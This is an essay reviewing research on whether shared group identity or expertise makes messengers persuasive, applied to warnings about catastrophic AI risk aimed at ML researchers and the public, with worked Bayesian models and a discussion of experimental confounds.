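# Telling shared identity apart from expertise in messenger credibility

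## Two reasons to believe a messenger

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Why might another machine learning (ML) researcher believe the warning?

The arguments may persuade readers on their own, but readers also consider who is speaking, and Coxon gives them two different reasons to believe him. He belongs to their professional group, the people who train ML systems for a living. He also appears to know the subject and to mean what he says. ML researchers nearly always encounter the two reasons together, so it is hard to tell which one changed anyone's mind. Social psychologists, political scientists and health communication researchers have tried to separate the effects of the two, mostly on topics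 unrelated to AI.

### The basic terms

The messenger is the person or organization that people believe a message comes from, and the audience is the people who receive it and whose beliefs a researcher measures. Shared identity is the audience's sense that the messenger belongs to one of their own groups. Psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an in-group, and one that the person does not belong to an out-group. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, so a listener can see the same messenger as both a fellow scientist and a political opponent.

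Expertise is the messenger's competence on the specific question at issue. Someone can be excellent at training language models and know little about how complex systems fail. Perceived expertise is the audience's estimate of the messenger's competence. Trustworthiness is the audience's estimate of whether the messenger is sincere and means them well. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, a study of online health information, links expertise to the ability to know the truth and trustworthiness to the motive to tell it or bend it for gain. A drug company may know more than anyone else about its own medicine and still have a reason to slant the facts.

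Source credibility consists of perceived expertise and trustworthiness. The idea took shape at Yale in the early 1950s. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a history course four articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Students read identical text attributed to different sources. For the article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, some saw the name of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The students answered opinion questions five days before reading and again immediately afterwards.

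The main analysis used the 61 students who attended every session. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0 per cent for the high-credibility sources and 6.6 per cent for the low-credibility ones. The gap varied a lot by topic. On submarines it was 36 per cent against zero, while on cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The source's name affected whether students accepted the article's position, but they learned the facts equally well from either kind of source. Four weeks later the gap had closed, to roughly 12 per cent against 14, because agreement with the high-credibility sources had faded and agreement with the low-credibility ones had grown.

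Hovland and Weiss asked the students to rate only the trustworthiness of the sources (93.7 per cent called Oppenheimer trustworthy, 1.3 per cent *Pravda*). Yet Oppenheimer also knew far more physics than a newspaper's editors, and most American students in the early Cold War would have seen him as on their side. The experiment is good evidence that the name on a message matters, at least to Yale students and for a few weeks. But because competence, honesty and nationality all changed with the name, it could not show which of them mattered, and shared identity was already a possible explanation.

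In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) divide trustworthiness further into integrity, meaning honesty and adherence to scientific standards, and benevolence, meaning good intentions towards others. They had 237 people read a blog post by an invented scientist about an invented drug and rate him on pairs of opposites such as competent and incompetent. Ratings of his expertise correlated at 0.51 with ratings of his integrity and at 0.37 with ratings of his benevolence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Everyone judged the same blogger on the same limited information, so the correlations describe how readers form impressions. Those who find a stranger competent tend to find him honest too. An experimenter who tries to change only one of these impressions may therefore change the others.

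Shared identity came into the study of persuasion partly through work on minority influence, in which people who hold a view that few in their group share change the opinions of others. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) traces the field to the question of how, in science, an individual or school of thought with no authority or credibility can sometimes convince everybody else. Galileo is the standard example. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici answered that a minority succeeds by consistently refusing to compromise, which creates a conflict that eventually drives other people to examine its arguments. In experiments, a dissenter from inside the group is often more persuasive than one from outside, although Martin (1988), in *Minority influence and social categorization*, found that outsiders can do as well or better when people answer in private. Audiences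 also tend to find the inside dissenter more credible, which makes it harder to separate the effect of shared identity from that of credibility. Clark and Maass (1988) reported this difference in credibility in *The role of social categorization and perceived source credibility in minority influence*, but found that insiders were still more persuasive after adjusting for it statistically.

### Four messengers for an audience of ML researchers

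Suppose the audience is ML researchers and the question is whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A messenger may or may not share their identity, and may or may not be competent to answer that question, which gives four combinations.

| Messenger | Shared identity | Expertise on the question | If the audience is persuaded, the likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML researcher with a record of work on AI risk | Yes | Yes | Identity, expertise or both |
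| ML researcher who has never studied AI risk | Yes | No | Identity, if the audience knows about the missing record |
| Safety engineer from nuclear power who has studied AI failures | No | Yes | Expertise, if the audience recognises it |
| Film actor who has read a newspaper article | No | No | The arguments themselves |

We can separate the effects of shared identity and expertise by using the ML colleague without a record and the nuclear engineer as messengers, since each has one property without the other. Comparing the ML researcher with a record to the film actor cannot separate them, because those two messengers differ in both.

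Colleagues without a record are common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew various concepts. All of them had some familiarity with machine learning algorithms. But 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For "the AI alignment problem", the figure was 33 per cent. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but competence in ML is plainly different from competence on AI risk.

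Field's results also make shared identity harder to judge. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers in the sample averaged 1.57 for agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they knew somewhat less than the others about empirical ML. Some ML researchers might therefore see a colleague who works on safety as a member of a separate, though related, group. Whether a messenger counts as "one of us" depends on how the audience sees them, not on their job title.

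Almost all real warnings come from ML researchers with some standing on the question. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists the main ones since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. Coxon's warning followed. The list covers exits and mass statements from the laboratories, so it could not include outsiders. But the people who came forward to support Coxon were also established researchers, including Hinton and Paul Christiano, who has long worked on AI safety, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's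 human extinction warning* (2026).

How much expertise some of these messengers have is debatable. The 1,100 signatories presumably include engineers who have never worked on risk, and one can argue about whether a career in neural networks made Hinton an authority on extinction. But nobody doubts that they are ML insiders, people who build or have built ML systems professionally.

The closest exception is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long studied AI risk from outside the ML mainstream. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares co-wrote. Among attendees with little prior familiarity with the topic, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among those who called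 themselves experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. These results don't establish that experts resist an outsider, because all 89 respondents attended the same event, there was no comparison speaker, and people who know a subject well may be less likely to change their estimates whoever is speaking.

Shared identity and expertise can be mixed together in practice, as in a small study of ML researchers. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences to read or watch introductions to AI safety and rate them. The participants preferred material aimed at an ML audience, which was usually written by ML researchers and usually more technical and less philosophical. They rated a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk by the philosopher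 Joe Carlsmith lowest. In their comments, they asked to hear from AI researchers and complained about speculation.

That result looks like a preference for members of one's own group, or for people who know the field. It could equally be a preference for technical prose or milder claims, since readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention catastrophic risk. The ratings also measured liking, agreement and informativeness, not whether anyone changed their mind about AI. One reader proposed running the study again with the authors' names swapped. Gates replied that "status / perceived in-field expertise" did seem important but that a test probably wasn't feasible. "In-field expertise" combines the two reasons, because an expert in the field is both competent and a member of it. Gates's own talk ranked second although Gates was not an AI researcher, which seems to count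 against both reasons. But the talk reported what ML researchers had said in interviews, so perhaps the audience was responding to its colleagues' views.

### The same speaker before the public

Most members of the public have never trained a neural network, so they see Coxon or Hinton as an expert and not as a fellow member of their group. Even then, any extra persuasion may not come from expertise alone. An expert who works at an AI company also has inside access, ties to the industry and a possible motive, and a listener may react to any of these.

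Inside access can make an employee's warning more believable, since the employee has seen models that nobody outside has seen, but ties to the company can make it less believable. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, many observers took it for either a gaffe or calculated "fear marketing" shortly before the company's stock market flotation, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of an employment crisis, Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, called the warning "fear-based marketing", as Axios reported in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Coxon anticipated the suspicion and told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. People persuaded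 by him may be responding to his knowledge, to what he has seen or to what he gave up.

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared US adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, and the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences accounted for the difference. The label "AI scientist" may therefore make a speaker seem more expert but less trustworthy, and a poll that reports only the net effect would hide both changes.

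This audience also shares an identity with some messengers, but through party, religion or region. Lichtenberg notes that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. To a Republican voter, Cruz is a fellow Republican with no special competence, much like an ML researcher without a record speaking to an ML audience. But Cruz was reacting to a warning that insiders had already given, so the voter has heard from both insiders and a member of their own party.

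The messenger may matter more to the public than to ML researchers. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 data sets from experiments that compared a credible source with a non-credible one and measured attitudes at least twice. Credibility carried extra weight only among people who had no prior attitude to the topic and could not form one from the message, and in that group its effect faded quickly. This fits someone hearing about superintelligence for the first time better than someone who trains models. But many of the topics were things like fictitious products, and Field's survey suggests that plenty of ML researchers have not thought much about AI risk either.

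### Why it matters which reason is at work

The choice of who should deliver a warning depends on why people believe messengers. If they do so mainly because of shared identity, the messenger should resemble the audience. ML researchers should hear the warning from other ML researchers, and the public perhaps from local officials, clergy or veterans, who would need briefing but not a doctorate. If people believe messengers mainly because of expertise, the messenger should be the most competent person available from any field, and an ML conference should invite the nuclear safety engineer before a famous ML researcher who has never studied the question.

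Practitioners already act on guesses about why an audience believes a messenger. Gates concluded that more introductions written by ML researchers for ML researchers would be particularly useful. This is sound advice if the author's membership or perceived expertise produced the high ratings, but if technical style produced them, a capable outsider could write the same introductions. The general literature does not help much with the choice of messenger. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments, mainly to advise practitioners on when to use a high-credibility or a low-credibility source. The review found that the high-credibility source usually persuades more but is a liability under certain conditions. This supports preferring credible messengers in general, but leaves open whether an ML audience would find the engineer credible,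 or whether an equally credible colleague would persuade them more.

If the public doubts AI company employees mainly because it suspects them of marketing, the best messenger may be a retired or academic researcher who holds no shares in any AI company, even one who has seen less of the newest models than a current employee has.

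## Theories of how identity and expertise are connected

Whether an ML audience should hear from a colleague or a nuclear safety engineer depends partly on how listeners combine shared identity and expertise. Some researchers treat them as separate cues that add independently to a message's effect. Others think identity comes first, and that people see competence mainly in members of their own groups. A more recent possibility, from economics and cognitive science, is that a sensible listener treats shared group membership as evidence of how honest the speaker will be with her.

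### Separate cues that add up

Persuasion researchers have said little about how a messenger's qualities combine with the content of a message. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) found only a general intuition in Kelman and Hovland's 1953 work, that a trustworthy or prestigious source should give agreement a "boost", with no account of what form the boost would take. Some later writers seem to have treated a relevant fact about the source as one more argument to be added to the rest. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) cites the example of an attractive person advertising a beauty product, whose looks are themselves some evidence that it works. These writers were adding a messenger's qualities to the arguments. Adding two qualities of the same messenger to each other is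 a further step, though an easy one to take without noticing.

Sociologists developed status characteristics theory, a more exact additive theory, to explain who influences whom when a small group works on a problem. A status characteristic is a property whose states people value differently and use to infer ability. Education is a diffuse status characteristic because people use it to infer ability at nearly any task, while mathematical skill is a specific one that matters mainly for mathematical tasks.

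*Status Characteristics and Self-Categorization* (Barnum, McLeer and Markovsky, 2016) describes how group members infer ability from one another's characteristics. A characteristic affects their expectations when it distinguishes members of the group or seems relevant to the task. Members then expect more from whoever ranks higher on it, unless they have been shown that it is irrelevant to the task. They weight each characteristic by its relevance, combine the favourable and unfavourable ones separately, and add the two totals. The person with the higher total gets more chances to speak, a warmer reception and more influence.

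According to *Group Membership and Social Influence* (Barnum and Markovsky, 2007), each further characteristic that points the same way has a smaller proportional effect, and specific characteristics count for more than diffuse ones, other things being equal. In a meeting about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a record of studying AI failures is specific and a doctorate is diffuse. The nuclear engineer with such a record should therefore have more influence than the ML colleague without one, if the others know what each has studied.

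Sharing a profession with the audience has no obvious place in this calculation. Barnum and Markovsky point out that group membership does not meet the definition of a status characteristic. Most people agree that a doctorate ranks above no doctorate, but whether an ML researcher is an insider depends on who is listening. An additive theorist therefore has to treat shared identity as a separate cue. The engineer should then beat the film actor by about the same margin as the colleague with a record beats the colleague without one, because the difference in expertise is the same. If returns diminish, the margin between the two colleagues should be a little smaller.

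Status characteristics theory applies only to people who are trying to solve a problem together, believe it has a correct answer, and think they should consider each other's suggestions. An ML researcher reading a warning alone may not meet those conditions.

### Identity first

According to the self-categorization theory of social psychologist John Turner and his colleagues, when people think of themselves as members of a group, they pay less attention to individual differences and see themselves and their fellow members as interchangeable examples of the group. For example, an ML researcher at an ML conference sees the other attendees as ML researchers first. She expects to agree with them because they are the same kind of person looking at the same facts. When they do agree, she becomes more confident that her view is correct. When one of them disagrees, she becomes uncertain and may change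 her mind to resolve the uncertainty. Disagreement from an outsider causes her much less doubt because she had no reason to expect an outsider to agree.

In Turner's theory, as Barnum and colleagues summarise it, shared membership is a precondition for influence, so people do not judge competence first and then add something for membership. Barnum and Markovsky describe a further step, in which people see others as competent to the extent that they seem typical of the group. If that is right, perceived expertise is partly a product of shared identity. Hogg's *A Social Identity Theory of Leadership* (2001) applies the same idea to leaders. At first, the most typical member only appears to have influence, because the others are already conforming to a view that this member happens to hold. The member gains real influence as the others come to like him or her for being typical.

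Of the four messengers, both ML colleagues should persuade an ML audience, and the audience should overrate the competence of the colleague without a record. On a strict reading, competence persuades only when the messenger is a member of the audience's own group, so the engineer should be hardly more persuasive than the actor.

A warning can make a messenger seem less typical of her group, because typicality depends on what the group believes. In Field's survey, academics were much more likely than safety researchers to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. If an academic audience regards that scepticism as the normal ML view, a colleague who warns of catastrophe becomes less typical. The audience may grow uncertain, or it may decide that she is really a "safety person" and no longer one of them. The theory allows for either response, so it is hard to use it to predict the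 effect of a warning.

Group boundaries can also widen. If the engineer persuaded the audience, a defender of the theory could say that the audience had seen a fellow technical person. That may well be true, but researchers can test the claim that influence requires shared membership only if they find out in advance which group people place the messenger in.

Barnum and Markovsky tried to combine Turner's theory with status characteristics theory. They argue that people facing an uncertain task use a strategy that has worked before and accept suggestions from members of their own group. These people judge insiders' contributions more favourably, come to see insiders as the sort of people who lead and outsiders as the sort who follow, and infer that insiders are generally more able. Status characteristics theory then applies as usual. In the later version by Barnum and colleagues, being typical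 of the group and having high status affect influence in the same ways. As a simplification, and having no evidence to the contrary, they also assume that membership and status count equally. If they are right, observing who influences whom can never show whether membership or status was responsible.

### Identity as evidence

A listener may also have good reasons to trust members of her own group. An ML researcher knows that bad press and a halt to research would hurt her colleague as much as her, so the colleague has little to gain from raising a false alarm. She cannot be as sure that an outsider has little to gain.

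*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) formalises this reasoning for political messages. Suppose a voter does not know whether an economic reform would help her, and a speaker who shares her moral values recommends it. She may conclude that the speaker is better informed (competence-based trust) or wants the same economic results as she does (preference-based trust). Either conclusion should make the recommendation more persuasive than the same words from a stranger, even if she feels no loyalty to anyone. The two kinds of trust predict different responses to an outsider. She ignores an incompetent speaker because his message is uninformative, but she has a reason to move the other way if the speaker's interests oppose hers, which Bonomi calls backlash.

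A small model can combine knowledge and honesty in one calculation using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief. It resembles a model that the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003. As Collins and colleagues describe that earlier model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if flipping a coin, which may be weighted towards one answer. A previous version, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, places a partly reliable source between a "randomizer" and a "truth-teller".

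Suppose a listener believes that a speaker is informed about AI risk with probability *e* and honest with her with probability *t*. If the two are independent, he is both with probability *r* = *e* × *t*, in which case he warns exactly when the danger is real. Otherwise he warns with probability *q*, whether or not the danger is real.

If the danger is real, she will therefore hear a warning with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*, which covers the reliable speaker, who always warns, and the unreliable one, who sometimes does. If there is no danger, only an unreliable speaker warns, with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a warning points to real danger:

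*L* = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*] / [(1 − *r*)*q*]

Under Bayes' theorem, the listener multiplies her odds by *L*. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.2 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 0.25, and suppose *q* is 0.5. She thinks the nuclear engineer is probably informed (*e* = 0.8) but has no idea whether he is being honest with her (*t* = 0.5), so *r* is 0.4. He would warn with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. *L* is therefore 2.33, which raises her odds to 0.58 and her probability to 0.37.

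| Messenger | *e* | *t* | *r* | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML colleague with a record | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.56 | 0.53 |
| ML colleague without a record | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| Nuclear engineer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| Film actor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.29 |

The numbers are illustrations, and 0.5 is a generous estimate of what the actor knows. The engineer knows more, and the listener trusts the colleague without a record more, but both move her belief equally. The most effective way to make each of them more persuasive therefore differs. If the colleague studied the subject and raised *e* to 0.8, her belief would reach 0.53, whereas making him seem more honest, with *t* at 0.95, would raise it only to 0.41. For the engineer, evidence about his motives would help far more than another qualification.

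The two advantages together add more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with the actor, either advantage alone adds about 0.07, so an additive theory would predict a gain of 0.15 from both, putting the colleague with a record at 0.44. The model gives 0.53, a gain of 0.24. It needs no special psychology of groups to produce this result, because it multiplies honesty by knowledge, so each adds more when the other is higher.

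The extra gain does not appear for every listener. If a listener starts at 0.5 and thinks that an unreliable speaker would hardly ever warn (*q* = 0.05), the actor takes her to 0.88, a speaker with one advantage to 0.93 and a speaker with both to 0.97. The combined gain is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, because she has little room left to move. Finding that identity and expertise reinforce each other therefore does not confirm Turner's theory, although that theory also implies that competence counts for more in an insider.

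### What listeners assume about an unreliable speaker

The chance that an unreliable speaker would warn anyway, *q*, matters as much in the model as honesty or knowledge. With *r* at 0.4 and a starting belief of 0.2, a warning raises the listener's belief only to 0.30 if she thinks such a speaker would warn nine times out of ten, but to 0.66 if she thinks he would do so one time in ten. Those who heard "fear marketing" in warnings from AI companies were in effect assuming a high *q*. Coxon's statement that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested gave listeners a reason to assume a lower one.

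Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, argue that listeners in politics keep track of this kind of bias specifically. They imagine a politician who repeatedly defends policies that you know were disasters. You would expect him to praise a policy of his party's that you know succeeded, whereas if you thought he was only unreliable, you would expect him to condemn it. In their two studies, as in earlier research, speakers were more persuasive when they argued against their own side. An ML researcher who warns about ML has this advantage with any audience that expects ML researchers to defend their field. Being an ML researcher could therefore make someone convincing to the public for a different reason than it makes them trustworthy to other ML researchers.

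The results also depend on what the model assumes about dishonesty. In the model above, a dishonest speaker's statements carry no information. Young and de‐Wit describe another Bayesian model, in which an untrustworthy speaker says the opposite of what he believes. In that model, with the same four messengers and uninformed speakers who guess at random, the engineer, who is as likely to be dishonest as honest, no longer changes the listener's belief, and neither does the actor. The colleague without a record still raises it from 0.20 to 0.32, and the colleague with a record raises it to 0.42.

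A strict reader of Turner would predict this pattern, in which insiders persuade and outsiders have no effect however much they know. Here it arises only because the listener doubts that outsiders are honest with her. If she thought the engineer was more likely to lie than not, his warning would make her less likely to believe what he warned about. Collins and colleagues similarly suggest that people might take a used-car dealer's praise of one car as a reason to prefer the other.

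### How a warning changes the messenger's credibility

Listeners also revise their opinion of the speaker. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, an unexpected claim lowers the speaker's perceived reliability and an expected one raises it. In the worked example, the listener who started at 0.2 becomes more worried about AI, but her estimate of the engineer's reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.21. Her estimate of his expertise falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and her estimate of his honesty falls from 0.50 to 0.34. If she had started at 0.8, the same warning would have raised her estimate of his reliability to 0.52. Collins and colleagues found that people revise their view of a source in this way without prompting.

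Insiders may also seem competent because members of a profession or party tend to agree, and people rate those who agree with them as reliable. A group could therefore come to regard its own members as the experts without any favouritism. Young and de‐Wit suggest this about American voters who follow their own party's leader. Many psychologists attribute the habit to identity, but a voter who has agreed with a leader for years has some reason to consider that leader less biased than the opponent. A Republican who listens to Ted Cruz on AI may be doing so for the same reason.

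Hahn and colleagues tested whether people weigh source and evidence as the Bayesian model predicts. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which one character tells another, for example, that a drug is safe because fifty experiments, or only one, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced the other character should be. The source and the strength of the evidence each had a large effect on the ratings. Strong evidence from the good source scored higher than those two effects added together would give, as the model predicts, but this extra effect was much smaller than the other two.

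Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, found that people's ratings broadly matched a model containing both expertise and trustworthiness. In Young and de‐Wit's studies, predicted and reported beliefs about policies correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, but in the second study the correlation was only 0.38 for perceived expertise and 0.16 for perceived bias. So the models predict the direction correctly and the amounts roughly. But both teams asked about a third party in an invented dialogue, which Young and de‐Wit set in a fictional country. People may reason more dispassionately about other people's beliefs than when their own group is involved.

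### Identity as a reaction to threat

The trust models do not easily explain one result from Bonomi's own experiments. Readers who disagreed with a speaker's stance on abortion became less willing to accept his views on trade, but readers who agreed with it did not become more willing. A Bayesian listener should do both or neither, because her belief after hearing an unidentified speaker is an average of what she would believe if he were an insider and what she would believe if he were an outsider. If learning that he is an outsider lowers her belief, learning that he is an insider must raise it.

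Bonomi therefore proposes a model in which identity distorts belief and does not inform it. A message that attacks the core values of the listener's group makes her identify with the group more strongly, while a message that supports those values has no such effect. She also comes to think of the speaker's view as typical of the out-group, and then shifts her own belief away from it. Bonomi writes the strength of identification as χ (chi), a number between 0 and 0.5. For a question with two possible answers, the distorted odds are the undistorted odds multiplied by

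(in-group odds / out-group odds)^[χ / (1 − 2χ)]

where the in-group and out-group odds are those that she attributes to each group.

Suppose the engineer who moved the listener to 0.37 also told her that building AI is a disgrace. Suppose too that she now believes outsiders put the danger at 0.6 and ML researchers at 0.2. With χ at 0.1 she ends up at 0.32. With χ at 0.25 she ends up at 0.19, slightly below where she began, so the warning has backfired.

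In this model, an insider has no advantage over an anonymous speaker, and an outsider suffers no penalty just for being one. The engineer would lose his audience only by insulting it, a more hopeful prediction than Turner's. But Bonomi built the model to explain reactions to abortion and transgender rights in the United States, and people are probably harder to provoke over most professional identities. He also acknowledges that a more complicated Bayesian model might fit his results.

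### Whether the two effects can be separated at all

Self-categorization theory gives grounds for objecting to any attempt to separate shared identity from expertise. On this theory, if a researcher gives an insider and an outsider identical CVs, the audience will still see the insider as more competent. If the researcher then improves the outsider's CV until the competence ratings match, she is comparing an outsider with a better CV to an insider with a worse one. The difference that remains leaves out the part of the identity effect that worked by raising the insider's ratings.

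Turner's position was more radical, because he thought that group membership affects what people accept as evidence. For example, an ML audience might not regard a career in reactor safety as a qualification for talking about AI. On this view, expertise exists only by the standards of some group, so researchers cannot hold it constant while varying group membership.

The Bayesian account leads to a similar objection for a different reason. Only *r* enters the likelihood ratio, so no amount of data on what people believe after one warning can distinguish knowledge of 0.8 and honesty of 0.5 from the reverse. The listener's 0.53 can't be divided into shares due to honesty and knowledge, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into shares due to width and height. And if membership works only by making a speaker seem honest or informed, then an insider and an outsider with equal credibility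 must, by definition, be equally persuasive. Clark and Maass found that insiders remained more persuasive after statistical adjustment for credibility, but a Bayesian could reply that their ratings did not fully measure credibility.

A defender of the additive view can concede much of this. Researchers control what an audience is told, though not what it concludes, so they can measure how much more the colleague persuades than the engineer when both have the same stated record. They can do so even if part of the gap arises because the audience infers competence from membership, and even though they cannot divide a messenger's total persuasiveness between identity and expertise.

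The multiplication is also less of an obstacle than it looks. A researcher who knew the listener's starting belief and *q* could work back from her final belief to *r*, which equals *q*(*L* − 1) / [1 + *q*(*L* − 1)]. Since *r* is the product of knowledge and honesty, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. In the table, the model predicts that the reliability of the colleague with a record times that of the actor (0.64 × 0.25) equals the product of the other two (0.40 × 0.40), and a test could contradict this. In practice nobody knows *q* precisely, so the test would need good guesses about it.

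These replies answer the Bayesian objection better than they answer Turner. If an audience does not recognise reactor safety as relevant experience, it will not see the engineer and the colleague as equally qualified just because they have the same stated record. But researchers can measure, and have measured, how far group ties decide who counts as an expert, and the theory gives no reason to expect that these ties decide everything. The Bayesian difficulty is narrower, because it arises when researchers record only what people believe after the warning. It shrinks if they also ask what people think of the speaker's knowledge and motives, which they need to do before the warning because the warning itself changes the answers.

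## What an experiment must do to separate the two

The simplest experiment on messengers keeps the warning the same and changes who gives it. For example, a randomly chosen half of a group of ML researchers might read an AI warning from an ML researcher, while the other half read the same warning from a nuclear safety engineer. A reliable difference in agreement must then come from the change of messenger, but not necessarily from shared identity, because readers also use the messenger's profession to judge what she knows, what she wants and how much she earns.

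### What a label tells the audience

This experiment fails to meet a condition defined in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018). Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if changing the feature under study does not change any participant's beliefs about the background features.

If an experiment changes several features of the messenger at once, it has a bundled treatment, and the researcher cannot credit the effect to any one feature. Hovland and Weiss used an obvious bundle when they swapped Oppenheimer for *Pravda*. A job title alone is a less obvious bundle, because readers infer other features from it.

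Dafoe and colleagues' main example comes from research on why democracies rarely fight each other. In July 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans to imagine a country six months away from its first nuclear bomb. Some read that the country was a democracy, others that it was not. Everyone then answered ten questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and trade. Dafoe and colleagues call these placebo tests because they look for effects on things the experiment should not have changed.

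In the simplest version of the scenario, the two groups gave different answers to all ten questions. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. So if they were less willing to bomb it, the reason may have been that it was a democracy, or that they imagined it had these other traits.

These readers were behaving sensibly, since democracies do tend to be richer and more European. Dafoe and colleagues argue that people use such associations to fill in missing details. Researchers can therefore use these associations to predict where an experiment will go wrong. For example, ML researchers on average know more about AI than nuclear engineers do, and are more likely to own shares in an AI company. An audience will probably assume both about an ML messenger, and the first assumption would raise the messenger's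 credibility while the second would lower it.

Labels also affect beliefs about social class. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on welfare in which the applicant's name suggested that she was white (Emily) or black (Latoya). When they added a rating of the applicant as a worker, participants' assumptions about her work history and criminal record differed less by name, but their assumptions about whether she had grown up poor still differed. The samples were small (156 people without the rating and 312 with it).

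Whether any of this is a fault depends on the research question. In an earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), the same researchers distinguish the effect of describing something in a certain way from the effect of the thing itself. An organiser choosing a name for the top of an open letter wants to know the effect of the description, including the assumptions readers bring to it, and the simple experiment measures that. Someone who wants to know whether shared identity persuades people needs to hold readers' other beliefs about the messenger constant. Most researchers seem not to have noticed the difference, as Dafoe and colleagues found signs of awareness in only 14 per cent of the scenario experiments they reviewed.

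### Ways to hold the other beliefs still

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies in the democracy experiment. Asking some participants to treat the scenario as general, and not as a description of any real country, made no difference.

They also tried covariate control, which means stating the background details. Some participants read about the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This shrank but seldom removed the differences in beliefs about trade, alliances and closely related matters such as joint military exercises. It did not change the differences in beliefs about religion, race or region. A researcher who gives both messengers the same qualifications should therefore expect the audience's beliefs about their competence to become more similar, but its beliefs about their motives to differ as much as before.

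Stating a detail to hold it constant can make the confounding worse. If a scenario is set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" affects beliefs about religion more than it would elsewhere, because the two are more closely linked there. Something similar could happen if a nuclear engineer and an ML researcher are both said to work at a leading AI company. The audience may assume that the company hired the engineer to worry about safety and the researcher to build models, which would widen the gap in their presumed attitudes to risk. Adding details also makes the messenger seem less realistic.

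The most successful remedy was to write a natural experiment into the story. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one variant the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country stayed a democracy. Since a gunman's aim has nothing to do with a country's religion or wealth, readers had much less reason to change their beliefs about either. The differences on most placebo questions shrank sharply.

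This remedy has drawbacks too. It measures the effect of democracy only in countries where one shooting could end it, and readers may have sympathised with a wounded president. Dafoe and colleagues checked for sympathy with a reversed scenario, in which killing a dictator led to democracy, and got a similar result. People were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, so the flaw in the simple version did not change the direction of the estimated effect in this case.

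Such a story is harder to write about a messenger's profession. It could say that an oversubscribed university used a lottery to assign some applicants to its ML programme and others to nuclear engineering. Readers could then infer little from a messenger's profession about her upbringing or early talent, but they would still rightly conclude that someone who had spent years training models knew more about them. Expertise is largely a consequence of joining a profession, so no story about how someone joined can hold it constant.

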